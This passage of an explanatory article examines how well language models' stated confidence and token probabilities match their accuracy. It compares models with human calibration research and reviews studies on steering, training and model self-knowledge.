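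Miao and Ungar used a different method to find the directions, and the results were less simple. They subtracted the average activity for low-confidence replies from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The confidence and accuracy directions were partly aligned when the prompt asked only for confidence, with a cosine similarity as high as +0.26. They were largely opposite when the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

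They call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem produces activity inside the model that resembles confidence. But their combined prompt asked for the number before the solution, and they measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem could have.

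### Can the model write a better number?

Miao and Ungar tried to close the gap by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. On competition maths problems, adding the stated-confidence direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 45% to as high as 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to as low as 18%.

For each problem, they used the accuracy prediction as a target and chose the steering strength that should make the model write that number. The ECE fell for all three models:

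| Model | Token probability | Stated number | Stated number with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the figures in the table give ratios between 3.4 and 10.6. The token probabilities did very badly here, as expected for answers that follow written reasoning.

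Steering closed most of the calibration gap in this test, but it did not improve the model's own ability to estimate its accuracy. A separate formula, fitted to problems with known answers, predicted the accuracy, and steering made the model write that prediction. A tester with access to the model's internal activity could report the prediction directly. The steered figures are also averages of 50 stated numbers per problem, while a user who asks once gets only one number.

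Training can make the model state a more useful number without outside help. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) started with Gemma 3 4B, which stated nearly maximum confidence in 98% of its answers to trivia questions. The stated number had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure of how spread out the first-token probabilities were and 0.837 for the best formula based on internal activity.

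Cacioli ran the model ten times on each of 2,000 questions and trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The original preregistered plan excluded questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to state 95% confidence even more often, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

An unplanned second attempt included every question and raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained with the same numbers shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501. But the trained model stated almost only two values, 5% and 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%, so both values were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. The result shows that a small model can learn to put more of its information into the stated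 number, but it needs repeating because the attempt was not part of the original plan.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward instead of example numbers. If the model states probability *p*, it earns 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases are the same as

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

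The reward is one point for being right minus the Brier penalty, so it favours honest numbers as well as right answers.

The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 36% would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model did more than lower all its stated confidences to match its average accuracy.

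Guo and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. Most of it kept the same structure, and the two models' predictions differed mainly where the model writes the digits of its confidence. They conclude that training helped the model make better use of a weak signal that was already there. This conclusion agrees with the other studies of internal activity, but a model trained on right and wrong answers may also learn new clues about which questions it tends to get wrong.

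### Which signal to use

Token probability is the better choice for someone who runs an open model and wants to hold back its least reliable short answers. The tester should measure it and set the threshold under the same prompt that produced the answer. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token score for the same answers was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the original prompt, so a 50% threshold could hold back most of the answers after the bare question but let most of them through after the original prompt.

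If the model reasons at length before answering, the token probability of the final answer mostly reflects that reasoning. Sampling agreement is then a better measure if the tester can run each question repeatedly, and the stated number is the alternative that needs fewer runs. The stated number is also the right measure for testing how far people can trust the percentages they see in a chat.

Checking an answer from a person or another model is harder than checking the model's own. The token probability tends to be lower for an answer the model didn't produce under the same prompt, and the stated number barely separates right answers from plausible wrong ones. A threshold based on the model's own answers won't work for these answers, so the tester needs a set from the same person or model, already marked right or wrong.

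Testers should not read either the stated number or the token probability as a percentage until they have compared it with the results on similar items. When both are available, it helps to record both and look at the items where they differ most. Sometimes they differ because the question is bad, such as the one about where you met your best friend, and removing it improves the quiz.

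## Comparing models with people

People's percentages need the same check. In typical results from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about one time in five, and they were confident enough in those answers to risk money on them.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed in 1977 that the size of the error depends on how difficult the questions are. In one of their experiments, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They got 53% right, hardly better than guessing, but their mean confidence was 68%. On quite easy questions, people are underconfident. Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones are together called the hard-easy effect.

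*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly find out how their judgments turned out.

### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

A respondent can show the hard-easy effect without any tendency to be too sure. Suppose a quiz has 100 hard items, on which the respondent is right 60% of the time, and 100 easy items, on which the respondent is right 90% of the time. The respondent says 60% when an item feels hard and 90% when it feels easy. But the feeling is unreliable: 30 of the hard items feel easy, and 30 of the easy items feel hard. If those items are otherwise like the rest of their group, the results are:

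| | Items | Right | Mean confidence | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 100 | 60 | 69% | 9 points |
| Easy items | 100 | 90 | 81% | −9 points |
| Answers given at 60% | 100 | 69 | 60% | −9 points |
| Answers given at 90% | 100 | 81 | 90% | 9 points |
| All | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0 points |

The respondent is overconfident on the hard items and underconfident on the easy ones, although mean confidence over the whole quiz exactly matches accuracy. On a calibration curve, the same answers look overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu pointed out in 1994 that random error can make one set of judgments look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the researcher groups them.

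Better calibration can make the hard-easy effect larger. If the respondent learns to say 81% instead of 90% and 69% instead of 60%, the calibration curve becomes perfect, but mean confidence is then about 73% on the hard items and 77% on the easy ones. Overconfidence on the hard items and underconfidence on the easy ones each grow from 9 points to nearly 13. The effect would disappear only if the respondent could tell which items were hard.

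So the hard-easy effect alone is poor evidence that people are biased, and so is the 75% accuracy at 90% confidence. Mean overconfidence over a representative set of questions is better evidence, because errors that go up as often as down cancel in the average. They don't cancel at the bottom of a half-range scale, where errors can only raise the stated confidence. Noise could therefore explain some of the 15-point gap for the children's drawings, but to explain all of it, the upward errors would have to average about 15 points per drawing. Studies that chose their questions at random also still found overconfidence. People seem somewhat overconfident on general-knowledge questions, but less than the results on hard questions suggest.

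*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that researchers had called overconfidence: thinking you did better than you did, thinking you did better than other people, and being too sure that you know the truth. Moore and Healy attribute much of the first two to a lack of information. People know little about how well they did and even less about how others did, so they guess close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who gets 3 out of 10 on a surprisingly hard quiz might guess 5 for themselves and 6 for everyone else. That person overestimates their own score but still believes they did worse than average. On an easy quiz, someone who gets 9 might guess 8 for themselves and 7 for the others.

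Michael and colleagues point out that asking for a probability on each item can't separate the first kind of overconfidence from the third, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. To separate them, a tester can ask respondents to estimate their total score and say how sure they are of that estimate. For example, a student who is certain she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is too confident in her estimate.

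### What practice with feedback improves

In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 training study, people gave 200 probabilities in each of eleven sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern.

Some kinds of feedback improve people's calibration more than others. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Telling people how the events had turned out had very little effect. Showing them their calibration improved it and reduced their tendency to give probabilities that were too high. This improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions.

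These gains may be sudden because people mainly learn to adjust their numbers. The respondent in the example could become calibrated this way without getting better at noticing which items are hard. Such an adjustment would also explain why training carries over so poorly to other tasks, since a different task may need a different one.

Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) tested the two skills separately. Feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence, while information about the subject they were judging improved their discrimination. A trainer who wants to improve both therefore has to teach the subject as well as show people their calibration curves.

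### The hard-easy effect in language models

Michael and colleagues looked for the same pattern in eleven models from 2024 and 2025, and registered their analysis plan in advance. They used six sets of questions, including 2,503 true/false trivia questions. The models reasoned before answering on all but one set, and stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Their mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

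Those averages depend on how much weight each set gets. If the six sets are weighted equally, individual models average 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The table gives the averages over the eleven models for each set.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | 25 points |
| Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
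| True/false trivia | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Life expectancy | 61% | 53% | 7 points |
| Science, multiple choice | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

Like people, the models were overconfident on the sets where they did badly and underconfident on the two where they did best. But the sets differ in more than difficulty. The logic result comes from just 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply. In another set, the prompt presented supplied answers as the models' own, which tends to raise a model's confidence. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96% on that set, although only 52% of the answers were correct.

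On the true/false trivia, ten of the eleven models were overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time, with a mean confidence of 99%. OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate, at 86%, but its mean confidence was 83%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 69% of the time, with a mean confidence of 86%. A model's usual level of confidence affects its result as much as its knowledge does.

Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of a question. A typical question is how old an American man will be when he dies, given that he has lived to at least 25. The model names an age and then gives the probability that the true age will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of it. A narrower range makes the question harder.

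The true probability comes from US life tables. These give *q*ᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. If *S*ᵢ is the chance that a person now aged *a* reaches age *i*, then the probability that a guess *g* is within *r* years is

P = Σ *S*ᵢ · *q*ᵢ, for *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*

where *S*ᵢ is the product of (1 − *q*ⱼ) for all ages *j* from *a* to *i* − 1. If a man has a 55% chance of reaching 80 and a 6% chance of dying at that age, for instance, age 80 adds 0.55 × 0.06, or 3.3 percentage points. The tester can then compare the stated confidence with an exact probability, not with a single right or wrong answer, which removes much of the chance variation of an ordinary quiz.

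At the hardest level, within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. At the easiest, within twenty years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

The models behind these averages differed greatly. When a question's difficulty rose by 10 percentage points, overconfidence rose by an average of 7.3 points in the six "chat" models but by only 1.7 in the five that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose the most, by 10 points, which means its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

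Some reasoning models may have recalled the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 72% of replies from DeepSeek-R1, 71% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from o3. It found strong evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies, yet that model's overconfidence rose by only 1.8 points per 10 points of difficulty. A model can therefore adjust its confidence to difficulty fairly well without recalling the tables.

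The chat models also rounded more. On LifeEval, 91.4% of their numbers were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. People favour round numbers too. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gave multiples of 5% only 18% of the time, about what picking whole percentages at random would produce.

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect in models the same way Erev and colleagues explained it in people. In both accounts, confidence is a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This explanation fits the trivia questions better than LifeEval. The respondent in the example couldn't tell which items were hard, but a LifeEval question states whether the guess must be within one year or twenty. A model that hardly lowers its confidence for the narrower range has failed to use information given in the question.

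None of these models is current. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about open conjectures in 2026, which fits the pattern for hard questions, but Khaitan and colleagues' test included no easy questions for comparison. The reasoning models of 2025 showed little of the effect on LifeEval, so newer models may show less of it on ordinary questions too.

### Whether models respond less to difficulty than people do

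Michael and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether models or people adjust their confidence to difficulty better. Xu and colleagues compared three older models with Moore and Healy's human data and found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did.

The published accuracies and calibration errors show that the models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy on harder tests. On college biology, Llama 3 70B got 90% right, and its mean confidence was within 1.4 points of that. On expert chemistry, it got 31% right with an expected calibration error of 0.507, which puts its mean confidence at about 81% if it was overconfident at every level. Its accuracy therefore fell by 59 points, while its confidence fell by only about 9. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 60 points between high-school biology and expert chemistry, while its confidence,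 by the same calculation, fell by 8 to 14 points.

The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest. Xu and colleagues couldn't get Moore and Healy's original questions, so the models answered different ones. The way they asked for confidence also mattered. When GPT-4o answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, its confidence fell by 20 to 30 points between the same two subjects, while its accuracy fell by 56. Its confidence also followed difficulty more closely when it estimated its score without answering. Some of the insensitivity therefore comes from asking for a percentage with each answer.

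Questions that are harder for people aren't always harder for a model. GPT-4o did slightly better on college biology than on high-school biology, so it had no reason to be less confident on the college questions. Researchers who judge difficulty by school level would mistake unchanged confidence there for a failure to notice difficulty.

### People and models on the same questions

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies between late 2023 and early 2025. They predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified quick sketches and answered two sets of trivia questions. In the last three studies, the respondents estimated their total score before and after the main round, with no feedback in between.

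In the sketching task, people predicted on average that they would identify 13.1 of 20 drawings, identified 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT predicted 13.2, identified 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0, identified fewer than one, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

The trivia studies are closer to an ordinary true/false quiz, since every question had two possible answers and a confidence scale from 50% to 100%. One quiz had 22 questions about popular culture, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on unpublished data so that nobody could look up the answers. The table gives the average number of correct answers and the average estimates.

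| | Trivia (22): right | Before | After | University (30): right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

In the Carnegie Mellon University news article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Trent Cash, the study's lead author, gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate about 16. The sketching task fits this pattern, and the university quiz roughly does, though its improvement was only marginally significant.

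The popular-culture quiz is an exception, because people's estimates were already accurate before they started and fell too low afterwards. They estimated 9.7 correct answers out of 22, although guessing gets 11 right on average. Their estimate also contradicted their confidence ratings, since the scale's minimum of 50% per answer implies a total of at least 11. Claude Haiku improved its estimate in both quizzes, and Claude Sonnet improved its estimate in the popular-culture quiz.

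ChatGPT and Gemini never estimated their performance more accurately after answering than before, and they usually did worse. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on the experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience. The models may also do worse because they make the later estimate in a chat that already contains their answers, and models tend to be more confident in answers from their own turn. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

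Neither group was clearly better at estimating its score. The average distance between estimated and actual score was smaller for the model in 13 of 24 comparisons, larger in seven and about equal in four.

Discrimination was close to chance for people on both trivia quizzes, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52, while the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. But the human figures pool everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage. Suppose one person says 70% for a right answer and 60% for a wrong one, and another says 90% and 80%. Each has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the second person was more confident in their wrong answer than the first was in their right one. Confidence scales differ less between runs of one model than between people, so pooling probably lowers the models' AUROCs less.

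Cash and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each person and averaged the results. By this measure, people scored 0.57 on the university quiz, level with Gemini and slightly above the other three models, which scored 0.53 to 0.55. On the popular-culture quiz, people still scored lower than every model except Claude Haiku.

### A quiz competition

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) compared people and models without asking the people for a percentage. They held trivia competitions in which a moderator reads out clues to a single answer, from hard to easy, and either team can interrupt with a buzzer. In their example, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5, so a team has to judge when it knows enough to answer.

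Seventeen teams of experienced players played 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Mistral 7B. The models' answers were prepared in advance, and a model buzzed when the token probability of its answer passed a fixed threshold. At their peak, the best quarter of the human teams buzzed correctly more than twice as often as the best model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did.

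Human teams generally had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes than the models. More knowledge doesn't explain this advantage, because for most of each question, three quarters of the players in a separate survey were less accurate than the top models. When their current answer was right, the survey respondents were more than 50% likely to buzz for most of each question, while the models were less than 45% likely. When their current answer was wrong, the models were usually more likely to buzz than people were.

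However, the questions were written to be harder for models than for people. The writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked and revised each question until the model kept guessing wrong almost to the end of it. Their instructions encouraged clues that led the model to confident wrong guesses, while editors checked that people could still answer. Choosing questions this way creates overconfidence in models, much as choosing surprising city pairs creates it in people. *GRACE* therefore shows where models are more confident than people in wrong answers, but it can't show how often this happens with ordinary questions.

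A buzz also gives less information than a percentage. A right answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so a team expects to gain from answering whenever its chance of being right is above one third, though it may gain more by waiting for another clue. The best moment to buzz depends on the opponent as well as the team's confidence. The models couldn't adapt to this because Sung and colleagues had set their thresholds using games with older, easier questions.

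Sung and colleagues' CalScore has a different problem. It adds a model's confidence for a right guess and subtracts it for a wrong one, giving more weight to clues where few human teams have answered correctly. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and states confidence *c*, it can expect 0.7*c* − 0.3*c* = 0.4*c*. This is highest when *c* is 100%, so CalScore isn't a proper scoring rule. A model could improve its result by stating 100% confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

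### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should answer the same questions on the same scale. A person can't report a token probability, so the model has to state its confidence too. Steyvers and Peters call such explicit statements the true test of a model's metacognitive confidence. Both groups should also have the same sources of information. Daniel Oppenheimer, a co-author of Cash's study, told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and give a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

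Incentives are harder to match, because nobody can pay a model. Cash and colleagues paid people one or two cents for each right answer and five or ten cents for an accurate estimate of their total. A tester can still give both groups the same instructions and explain the same scoring rule. Calibration tests are better without prizes for the highest score, like the gift cards in the *GRACE* competitions, because such prizes can reward bold answers.

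Accuracy also has to be similar. Claude Sonnet got 73% of the popular-culture questions right and people got 52%, so the hard-easy effect alone could make people look more overconfident than Sonnet, even if both judged their own knowledge equally well. But matching accuracy is often impossible when both groups answer the same questions. One solution is to include questions at several levels of difficulty, plot overconfidence against accuracy for each group, and compare the groups where their accuracies overlap.

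The tester should set difficulty levels in advance, for example by topic, and not by removing questions that a model got right. The tester also can't rely on how hard people find the questions. People and models mostly struggled with the same questions on the university quiz, but on the popular-culture quiz, the questions that people found hard were largely unrelated to those that the models found hard.

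Standard errors measure different things for a group of people and for a hundred runs of one model. Before the popular-culture quiz, people's predictions had a standard deviation of 3.8 questions, and Claude Sonnet's had one of 0.6. Dividing by the square root of the number of respondents or runs gives standard errors of 0.36 and 0.06. The human figure shows how much the average might change with a different group of people. The model's figure shows only how much the average might change with more runs of the same model, not how much it might differ for other models. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent and that this may bias their statistical tests.

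Luck also affects the two groups differently. A person who guesses on all 22 questions and predicts the expected score of 11 will still miss the actual score by about 1.9 on average. Some people get lucky and others don't, so most of this cancels in the group's average score. But if a model gives the same guesses in every run, a hundred runs repeat the same lucky or unlucky score and make a chance result look stable. The bootstrap should therefore resample both people and questions for the human group, but only questions for a single model. A claim about models in general requires data from many different models.

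The result also depends on who is tested, so a claim that models are better calibrated than people is incomplete unless it specifies which people. Cash and colleagues point out that they compared average people with the best models, since weak models never reach the market. The *GRACE* teams were experienced players, but only the best teams beat the top models.

### What readers infer from a model's wording

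Most users never see a confidence percentage, so they judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. Chatbots don't add words about their confidence by default, so a wrong answer can sound confident (UC Irvine, 2025, describing research by Mark Steyvers and colleagues).

Steyvers and colleagues gave people a stated-confidence quiz about a model's answers. Readers saw each answer with the model's explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. They also had more confidence in the answers than the model's own token probabilities supported. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

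When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the model's explanations to express doubt that matched its token probabilities, readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

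## Whether a good score shows self-knowledge

A respondent can do well on a stated-confidence quiz by judging how hard each question is for anyone, without using any information about their own knowledge. Suppose Ann takes a quiz with 50 easy items, which people like her get right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they get right 60% of the time. She states 90% confidence on every easy item and 60% on every hard one, and gets 45 of the easy items and 30 of the hard ones right. Her calibration is perfect and her AUROC is 0.70, about the average for stated numbers in Kim and Kang's experiment. But a stranger who knew how people usually do on these questions could have given the same confidence numbers for her.

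The respondent who always says 50% can be calibrated without self-knowledge, but has no discrimination. Ann has both calibration and discrimination, but she still hasn't shown that she knows anything about herself.

### Telling self-knowledge from difficulty

One way to check for self-knowledge is to look only at items that are equally hard for other people. A tester can estimate an item's difficulty from the share of other people or models that got it right. The stranger gives all 50 hard items the same confidence, including the 30 that Ann gets right and the 20 she gets wrong. If Ann is more confident on the 30 than on the 20, she is using information that the stranger lacks.

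But Ann may only know that she is good at geography and bad at chemistry, and a friend who had seen her past results would know that too. A stricter test compares her predictions with those of an outsider who has studied her record. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes this test for language models, in which researchers train one model to predict its own successes, train a second model on the same record, and check whether the first still predicts itself better than the second does.

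They also suggest training a model on one kind of question and testing it on a very different kind. A model that has only learned which features of trivia questions predict failure shouldn't do well on computer programs. Another option is to change what the respondent knows. If Ann looks up ten of the hard answers, her confidence in those ten should rise, while the stranger's numbers stay the same.

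### Predicting success before answering

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they would answer a question correctly, and noted that a model could be learning how hard the question is in general.

For each trivia question, they ran the model 30 times at temperature 1 and marked each answer. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The penalty was the logarithmic score, so the best predicted probability of "I know" for that question was 20/30, or 67%. The prediction came from an extra output they added to the model, not from a number the model wrote.

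They then tested the largest model on new trivia questions and on four other kinds of task. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on every task except the school maths problems. For these scores, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, broader training |
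|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

When asked whether it could complete a passage, the model trained on trivia gave a low probability for nearly every one, so its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. On arithmetic, which was just as unfamiliar, its AUROC was higher than on trivia. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because anyone can see that a sum with long numbers is harder than one with short numbers. Testing on new tasks works best when the difficulty isn't obvious from the questions.

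P(IK) also changed when the model was given new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. So the prediction changed with what the model could answer. But the stranger would also expect Ann to do better with the article on her desk, so this result fits both explanations.

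A high P(IK) doesn't always mean knowledge either. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (one that is neither 1 nor a prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picks whole numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) could be high even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite.

### Two models with different knowledge

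Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design, A and B, to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, and model B on one copy of that collection mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned to predict P(IK) from its own results on trivia questions.

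Models A and B mostly got the same questions right, so the useful questions were the 650 that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

From the first column to the second, A's average fell by 5.5 points and B's rose by 6.8. If both models had estimated only how hard the questions were for anyone, their averages should have moved in the same direction. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, though not much, since each model gave an average of less than 50% even to the questions that it alone got right.

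Each model had trained on its own record, so it could still have learned which topics it was good at, as Ann's friend did. A second experiment therefore trained both models on both records. In predicting A's successes, model A then had an AUROC of 0.8633 and model B had 0.8631. In predicting B's successes, model B had 0.8717 and model A had 0.8460.

One of the two models predicted itself better than the other model did. Model B may just have been a better starting point for any prediction of this kind. If that advantage was the same for both records, averaging the two differences cancels it and leaves an advantage for self-prediction of about 0.013. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging.

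### Later tests of privileged access

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mind that nobody else can get by observation. Binder and colleagues found stronger signs of something like it, but for a different kind of prediction. They asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt, or whether they would choose an even number. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

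Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its behaviour on new tasks correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so general ability can't explain the result.

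Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from another model, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The experiment is like teaching Ann some answers and checking whether her confidence changes to match.

One proposed explanation is that a model predicts the second character of its reply by working out the reply internally and then reading off that character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. A model could state its confidence similarly, by working out an answer internally and reporting how probable that answer was.

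But the second character of a reply depends only on the model, while whether an answer is right also depends on the world. A model could know exactly what it will say and still not know whether a puck fits in a golf hole. The advantage also disappeared for some behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate.

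Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also objected that a model may predict itself well only because its answers resemble its own behaviour more than another model's answers do. A near-identical model would then predict it just as well, without privileged access. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word comes next, and checked whether each model's replies matched its own token probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of privileged access. The results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before special training.

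In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity at the end of each question and fitted a probe, a formula that used this activity to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then fitted the same kind of probe to predict the first model's success from another model's activity on the same questions. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

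Over all the questions, a model's own activity was usually no better than another model's for predicting whether its answers were right. Ashuach and colleagues cite a consistent result from Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes made for one model. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's activity could also predict whether another was right.

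Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its success slightly better than the other model's activity did. With a larger model added to the comparison, the statistically significant gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would fit a signal from looking up facts in memory. Maths problems showed no advantage, perhaps because the structure of a problem makes it hard for every model.

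These gains are small. The largest was for Gemma on trivia, where the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for probes of Gemma's own activity and 0.50 for probes of the other model's. Over all the trivia questions, probes of Gemma's own activity reached about 0.75, so most of what they could predict was common to the models. However, these probes read a model's activity before it answers, so they could miss information that becomes available with the answer.

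Even if the model has a clear signal of this kind, it may not use that signal when it states a number. Miao and Ungar found that the internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence were mostly separate.

### What training on the quiz does

Training can improve a model's stated numbers, but the improvement may come from learning to recognize hard questions. Lin and colleagues came close to teaching GPT-3 which questions are hard when they trained it to state its confidence in arithmetic. They sorted the problems into types, such as adding numbers with a certain number of digits, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and used that accuracy as the target confidence for every answer of that type. They acknowledge that the target could be wrong for an easy case such as 10 × 10, because most two-digit multiplication is hard for GPT-3. Training on that target would teach the model to state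 low confidence even if it could tell that its answer was right.

The training problems used addition and subtraction. One set of new test problems used multiplication and division, and the other had problems with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The table gives Brier scores. The constant is the single number that would have scored best on the training problems.

| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
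|---|---|---|
| Stated number after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |

The stated numbers transferred well to the first set. GPT-3 was much more accurate there than on the training problems, and its stated confidence rose, but not enough to match. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers were no better than the constant and worse than the token probability.

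Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty that it already had. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as full training, and fifty examples are too few to teach many new clues about difficulty. They also built a simple formula from the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. The formula did worse than the trained model on both sets, but on problems with several right answers the difference was small, at 0.297 against 0.290. (The trained model's scores in this comparison differ from those in the table.)

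The argument shows that GPT-3 probably didn't learn everything from the training examples, but not that it already had self-knowledge. A model trained on many maths textbooks may already represent how hard a problem is for people, and a few examples could be enough to link that difficulty to a percentage.

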